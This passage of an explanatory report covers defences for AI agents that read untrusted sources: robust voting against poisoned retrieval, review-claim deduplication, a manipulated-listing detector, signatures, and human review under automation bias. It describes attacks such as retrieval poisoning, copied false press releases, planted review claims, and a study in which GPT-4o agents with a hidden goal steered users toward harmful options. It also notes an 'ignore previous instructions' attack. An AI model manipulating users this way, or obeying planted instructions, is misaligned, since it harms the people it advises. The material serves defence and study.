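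*PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) avoids the extra model calls. It turns small combinations of documents into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then looks for the tightest cluster that contains more than half of the combinations. Most combinations must therefore be clean, meaning that they contain no false documents. Ten documents form 45 pairs, of which 28 are clean if two documents are false, but only 21 if three are. On one dataset, with 20% of the documents poisoned, the method answered 71% of questions correctly and the attack succeeded 1% of the time.

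PRA-RAG's guarantee limits how far the combined meaning can shift, which is weaker than a guarantee about the answer. Two sentences that differ only in a dose or a failure rate can have very similar meanings by this measure. The proof also assumes a clear separation between clean and poisoned documents to keep the result among the clean ones, although the paper says that it makes no such assumption.

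### One press release on six websites

All these guarantees assume a limit on the number of false sources, which the operator has to guess. RobustRAG also assumes that a single source can answer the question. No single supplier's report shows which of three pumps is cheapest overall, so the agent can't put that question to a vote. Xiang and colleagues suggest splitting such questions into simpler ones. The agent could ask several sources for pump A's failure rate, do the same for pumps B and C, and then calculate the costs.

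The sources must also be independent. Suppose A issues a press release with a false failure rate of 0.5%, and six trade websites copy it. Four other pages report 4% from their own tests. The agent counts six votes to four and accepts the false figure. The mathematics is still correct, because six false pages exceed the limit, but A needed only one press release to produce them all. If the agent grouped the pages by origin, the vote would be four to one against A.

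Copying makes it far more likely that many sources are wrong at once. If ten independent pages each had a 10% chance of being false, the chance that at least six were false would be about one in 7,000. If six of the pages copied one release, and that release had a 10% chance of being false, the chance of at least six false pages would be at least one in ten. The three analysts in the trading hierarchy had the same problem, because they all read one news feed.

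An agent can easily group pages with identical wording but may not recognise a rewritten press release. Grouping also doesn't help when no honest source exists. Only planted pages mention an invented substance such as blizyester, so a vote among pages about it would be unanimous.

### Counting each claim once: ANTIDOTE

Online reviews are especially easy to multiply. Hou, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *ANTIDOTE*, a November 2026 paper on shopping agents, respond by removing the advantage of repetition. One part of their system searches for a wider range of products. The other, SIEVE, uses a language model to extract each claim about a specific attribute, such as how noisy a kettle is, and discards general praise. It groups claims that mean the same thing, then records only whether anyone made them:

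x = 1 if at least one review makes the claim, and 0 if none does

Positive and negative claims have separate entries. Three hundred reviews that call a kettle quiet therefore have the same effect as one.

Hou and colleagues tested this on products from two Chinese shopping sites, JD and Taobao, in lists averaging about 52 items. They took the product the model had ranked last and added invented claims about its attributes to some or all of its reviews. The table shows how many places the product rose.

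| Model and defence | 20% of reviews altered | 60% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, no defence | 13 | 28 | 40 |
| GPT-5.5, SIEVE | 10 | 13 | 14 |
| Qwen3.5, no defence | 18 | 33 | 44 |
| Qwen3.5, SIEVE | 12 | 14 | 16 |

SIEVE removed most of the benefit of altering more reviews, but the product still rose at least ten places because the system does not check whether a claim is true. SIEVE worked much better against general praise, which raised the product only two places even when the researchers added it to every review. When the attacker knew how SIEVE worked, praise raised the product five places with GPT-5.5 and seven with Qwen3.5.

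Hou and colleagues did not report testing an informed attacker who invents claims about attributes. Such an attacker could make one claim about each of many attributes instead of repeating a few claims, and every new attribute would count.

The defence did not reduce the quality of recommendations. With GPT-5.5 on Taobao, the share of top-ten products that suited a simulated shopper, as judged by another model, rose from 56.0% to 58.2% with the full system and to 57.1% with SIEVE alone. But the full system processed about 197,000 tokens instead of 87,000 and took 34 seconds instead of 20.

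Ignoring repetition also discards useful evidence, because a fault that 300 buyers report counts no more than a fault that one buyer reports. A seller might exploit this by posting a single false complaint about a rival, which would count as much as hundreds of honest reviews that contradict it. The experiments tested only attempts to promote products, so they do not show how much harm such a complaint would do. RobustRAG has the opposite weakness, since it relies on honest sources outnumbering false ones. A shop that can confirm purchases could reduce both problems by counting each confirmed buyer once.

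### Removing suspicious text first: GuardAgent

Xiang and colleagues also recommend reducing the number of false sources before the vote. A detector could do this, and *GuardAgent* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2027) describes one for product listings. During training, a language model is given pairs of genuine and manipulated texts and tries to pick the manipulated one. After every three failures, it compares the texts it got wrong and revises a written set of rules. After training, it judges new listings using these rules and the three most similar stored examples.

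The detector caught 88% of manipulated Amazon product titles and wrongly flagged 3% of genuine ones. On Yelp business names, it caught 68% and wrongly flagged 1%. The same kind of model without rules or examples caught 32% and 17%, respectively. GuardAgent had the most trouble with attacks that replaced words with near-synonyms, which can look natural in a title.

Half the texts in these tests were manipulated, but the share in a real shop is probably much lower. If it were 1%, as with hidden text in résumés, the Amazon rates would give more than three false alarms for every manipulated listing caught.

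Yang and colleagues also trained the detector on six kinds of attack and tested it on a seventh, which it caught every time. This result is less impressive because the published example of that attack contains rows of exclamation marks and an order to ignore previous instructions. All seven were existing attacks, and none was designed to evade GuardAgent. The detector would find little to flag in a plainly worded lie about a failure rate, for the same reason that a filter can't recognise well-made fake news from its text alone.

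### What a signature proves

A digital signature gives an agent evidence of a text's source beyond what the text itself claims. The publisher computes the signature from the text with a secret key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. A successful check shows that someone with the secret key signed exactly this text. Checking signatures would have exposed the forged publishers' names in Lu and Zhang's experiment.

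Signatures can also help an agent count sources more reliably. If six websites republish A's signed press release unchanged, the signature links every copy to A, and the agent can count them as one source. The link disappears if a website rewrites the release. An agent could also allow one vote per verified publisher, so an attacker would need many verified identities to cast many votes. This works only if verified identities are hard to get. Certificates showing control of a web address would not be enough alone, because anyone can register an address and get one.

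A valid signature does not make a statement true. If A signs a report with a false failure rate, the signature check still succeeds. It also succeeds if a thief signs with A's stolen key. A signature does make it harder for A to deny making the claim later, which may discourage some lies.

For some facts, though, knowing who issued a statement almost settles whether it is true. A stock exchange decides whether to halt trading in a share, so an authentic notice from the exchange is nearly conclusive. Likewise, an insurer decides what its own policy requires. The forged dosing bulletin that Mindgard gave to Doctronic's chatbot would have failed a check against a list of real regulators' keys, because its supposed author did not exist.

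But a pump's failure rate isn't 0.5% just because A says it is. If the buyer asks a laboratory or other customers for their results, a signature can confirm that the results came from them.

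## Human review: do people catch a manipulated recommendation?

A signature can confirm that a laboratory issued a test result, but someone still has to decide whether the result justifies the recommendation. In many high-stakes uses, including Utah's prescription pilot and Brazil's courts, a person makes that decision. This check is a defence like any other, so its failure rate matters:

share of final decisions changed = a × m

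Here a is the attack success rate against the AI, and m is the share of manipulated recommendations that the reviewer accepts. If an attack changes 10% of recommendations and the reviewer accepts 60% of those, it changes 6% of final decisions.

The main reason to expect a high m is automation bias. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines this as the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. People with this bias act on wrong advice and overlook problems the system did not flag. An attacker can exploit either mistake, for instance by making a claims agent approve an invalid claim or a surgical model miss a bleed.

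### Professionals who received wrong advice

Researchers usually study automation bias by inserting errors into an AI's advice rather than by attacking the AI. The reviewer faces much the same problem in both situations, because the recommendation is fluent but wrong. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of this kind, held in Pakistan between June and August 2025. Forty-four physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on using AI had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could consult GPT-4o's recommendations as well as conventional references. Half received the recommendations unaltered, while the other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

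Physicians given error-free advice scored an average of 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those given flawed advice, a difference of 14.0 percentage points after statistical adjustment. Their leading diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% with flawed advice, an adjusted difference of 18.3 points.

These averages understate the effect of a wrong recommendation, because half of the advice in the flawed group was correct. If both groups did equally well on the cases with correct advice, the errors lowered the flawed group's results in the other three cases by about 28 points on the score and 37 points on the leading diagnosis. The averages also include physicians who never saw the errors, because about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

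The comparison group had correct AI advice, so the trial cannot show whether wrong advice is worse than none. Other experiments suggest it is worse. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, describes a simulation with 223 healthcare professionals in which incorrect AI recommendations lowered diagnostic accuracy below its starting level. *AI Consilium* (2026), a benchmark of AI second opinions, cites a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased recommendations also made clinicians less accurate.

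An earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues found a much larger effect. *Augmentation or erosion?* recounts that 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The table shows the share of mammograms the radiologists graded correctly.

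| Radiologists' experience | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The radiologists had the original image in front of them every time, and even the most experienced got more than half of the affected cases wrong. Wrong advice made up 30% to 50% of the cases in these two experiments, apart from the opening ten mammograms. In an ordinary office, one manipulated recommendation can follow hundreds of sound ones. Reviewers who rarely see an error have less reason to look for one, so a longer record of good advice may help the attacker, and m could be higher than in the experiments.

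The evidence from hiring and finance concerns biased advice, which is a reasonable stand-in for a manipulated ranking. In a University of Washington experiment, participants chose three candidates to interview from a group of five, four of whom were equally qualified. HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* reports that the researchers simulated the AI's suggestions to control how biased they were. Participants chose candidates of different races at equal rates when they saw no suggestions. *BiasLab* (2026), a study of bias in workplace AI, reports that those given racially biased suggestions picked the favoured candidates up to 90% of the time.

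Reviewers who followed the AI here were not obviously careless, because equal candidates gave them no strong reason to disagree. But Tang and colleagues found that GPT-4o was also easiest to sway when the options were close. Human review may therefore be weakest when an attacker is most likely to sway the AI.

The European Commission (2025) ran a larger experiment in which 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring and lending decisions. They were as likely to follow a discriminatory AI as one designed to be fair. They apparently could not tell the two apart, or did not act on the difference. No comparable trial with judges or lawyers appears to exist.

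People can also miss errors while checking for them. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants completed programming tasks with an agent that sometimes failed visibly and sometimes produced code with a silent defect. Many who missed the silent defects were highly confident. They ran generic checks that could not have revealed the fault, or misread evidence of it. A manipulated recommendation resembles a silent defect because the agent finishes the task and nothing appears broken.

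### Training and warnings

All 44 physicians in the Pakistani trial had taken the course, which included critical evaluation of AI output. The trial therefore shows that automation bias can persist after training, but not whether training reduces it. *Are You Sure?* (2026) studied how 303 people responded to deception that reached them through AI agents, and attributed their failures to mistaken ideas about how such systems work, not to carelessness. If that is right, showing reviewers how a stranger's document can change an agent's advice would help more than telling them to be careful.

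Warnings tied to particular cases look more promising. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 physicians trained in AI six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which again contained deliberate errors in three cases. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a red, amber or green light. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports that these physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those without the warnings (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), so the benefit could be small or substantial. The researchers tested both cues together, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

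The coloured light showed the average rating from three language models from different families. This works well for errors that affect only ChatGPT's answer, because the other models have not been misled. It would work less well if an attacker had altered the patient's record. All three models would then be given the same false record and might produce a green light for a manipulated recommendation, which could do more harm than showing no light.

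Frequent false alarms are another problem. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a study of AI systems that check software for security flaws, cites research on people in which false alarms often led users to stop relying on an aid. An operator would therefore need to measure how often the light turns red on sound advice as well as how often it catches errors.

### When the AI itself has a hidden goal

Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, studied a different danger, an AI built to mislead its user. They randomly assigned 233 participants to one of three agents built on GPT-4o. The neutral agent was meant to help. The second agent's prompt gave it a hidden goal, awarding it 100 points for steering the user to a particular harmful option, 50 for any other harmful option and none for the best one. The third had the same goal and a list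 of psychological tactics.

Each participant considered three hypothetical situations, which were either purchases, such as a fitness tracker, or emotional problems, such as a conflict with a friend. They rated four options, talked to the agent for at least ten turns, and rated the options again. The table shows how often their preference switched.

| Change in preference | Neutral agent | Hidden goal | Hidden goal and tactics |
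|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases: to a harmful option | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Purchases: to the best option | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| Emotional problems: to a harmful option | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Emotional problems: to the best option | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |

The paper's abstract gives slightly different figures for purchases, 35.8% with the neutral agent and 62.3% with the hidden goal. The hidden goal increased harmful switches by 27 or 33 percentage points, depending on which figures are right. The list of tactics added almost nothing to this increase. In the purchase scenarios, 13.2% of participants whose agent had only a hidden goal mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, as did 28.9% of those whose agent also had the tactics. The researchers did not ask about suspicion directly, so more participants may have been suspicious. Most participants still called these agents helpful.

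An honest agent that has been deceived is easier to review than these agents in some ways and harder in others. It has no reason to hide contrary evidence or to spend ten turns overcoming the user's doubts. If the reviewer asks where a figure came from, it will often point to the planted page. But the reviewer can't detect a false figure from the agent's manner, because the agent presents it just as it would a true one. Participants in Sabour and colleagues' study also had accurate descriptions of all four options, but an attacker who plants false evidence can corrupt the description itself.

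The experiment is most relevant to prompt injection, because a planted instruction can give an agent a hidden goal. It is less relevant to false criteria and false evidence, which leave the agent working for its user. Its participants also made choices for themselves in imaginary situations rather than reviewing an AI's work as part of their job.

### What a reviewer needs

A reviewer who sees only the agent's summary can check little more than whether it makes sense. Court staff in Brazil and Connecticut found the white text because they had the filings themselves. The physicians in the Utah pilot, by contrast, judged renewals from information the chatbot had gathered. The medical trials tested reviewers under favourable conditions, because the case descriptions and mammograms were genuine and only the advice was wrong. If someone also alters the clinical note, a doctor who reads it carefully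 may reach the same wrong answer as the AI.

The reviewer also needs to trace the advice to its sources. An explanation from the AI is a poor substitute, since a misled model can repeat the attacker's argument. In the study by Jabbour and colleagues, visual explanations did not remove the harm from biased advice. *Trusting the Tool* cites research finding that explanations can increase over-reliance but reduce it when checking the answer is easier than solving the problem alone, which may explain why results vary. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer more as advice becomes harder to verify. A claims agent could therefore help its reviewer more by supplying the shop's telephone number and the receipt number than by explaining why the receipt seems valid.

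Reviewers need time to check a recommendation. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists' decisions, time pressure appeared to strengthen the influence of AI advice. More experienced pathologists relied on the advice less, but this is not always an improvement, since experienced staff may also reject good advice. Having time is also not enough, since the Pakistani physicians had an average of twelve and a half minutes per case and still followed wrong recommendations.

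The best-supported remedy is to have reviewers record their own judgement before they see the AI's. *Trusting the Tool* cites evidence that this reduces over-reliance. Reviewers can still benefit from good advice when they work this way. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, summarised in *AI Consilium*, doctors diagnosed better with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave its opinion before or after theirs.

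Deciding first means doing the work twice, which removes much of the reason for using an agent. An organisation could limit the cost by doing this for a random sample of cases. If it samples a share q of cases, and an independent reviewer exposes a manipulated recommendation with probability d, then the chance that n manipulated recommendations all escape is:

P(none found) = (1 − q × d)ⁿ

If a reviewer checks a 10% sample of cases and catches half of the manipulated ones in it, a single attack has a 95% chance of escaping, but the chance that twenty attacks all escape is only 36%. Sampling can therefore reveal a campaign, such as a hidden line copied into many petitions, but it does little to protect a single patient or applicant whose case an attacker has targeted.

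### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act has rules on human oversight and manipulation for systems it classes as high-risk. These include many systems used in recruitment or to assist judges, and some AI in regulated products such as medical devices, but not shopping assistants.

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers, the companies that supply such systems, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. Providers must also enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias. Only certain uses of remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance, require two people to verify the result separately, with some exceptions.

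The trials suggest that awareness is a weak requirement, because the Pakistani physicians had studied how to evaluate AI output and still followed its errors. Article 14 does not expressly require that reviewers see the original documents, have a minimum amount of time or decide before they see the AI's answer. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act concentrates on providers and does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. If a hospital gives its doctors one minute per case, they could miss errors even with a well-designed interface.

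The European Commission's *Article 15* requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, providers must take measures against tampered training data and against inputs designed to make the model err. A hidden command in a résumé and a planted criterion both seem to fit this description. An invented job is a harder case because the applicant is allowed to submit a job history, and an agent that accepts a plausible lie may only have a vulnerability that human recruiters share. Regulators or courts will have to decide how far the duty extends to false evidence.

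Neither article applies yet, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed both. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI covered by the product-safety laws in Annex I. Systems already on the market by the relevant date will be exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. An employer could therefore keep using an unchanged résumé screener from 2026 without either article ever applying to it.

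The same regulation weakened a general duty on training. Organisations once had to ensure that staff who work with AI understood it well enough, but now they must only take measures to support that understanding. Providers also lack most of the technical standards that would explain how to comply. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, lists one standard, on quality management, as published and the rest as still in development.
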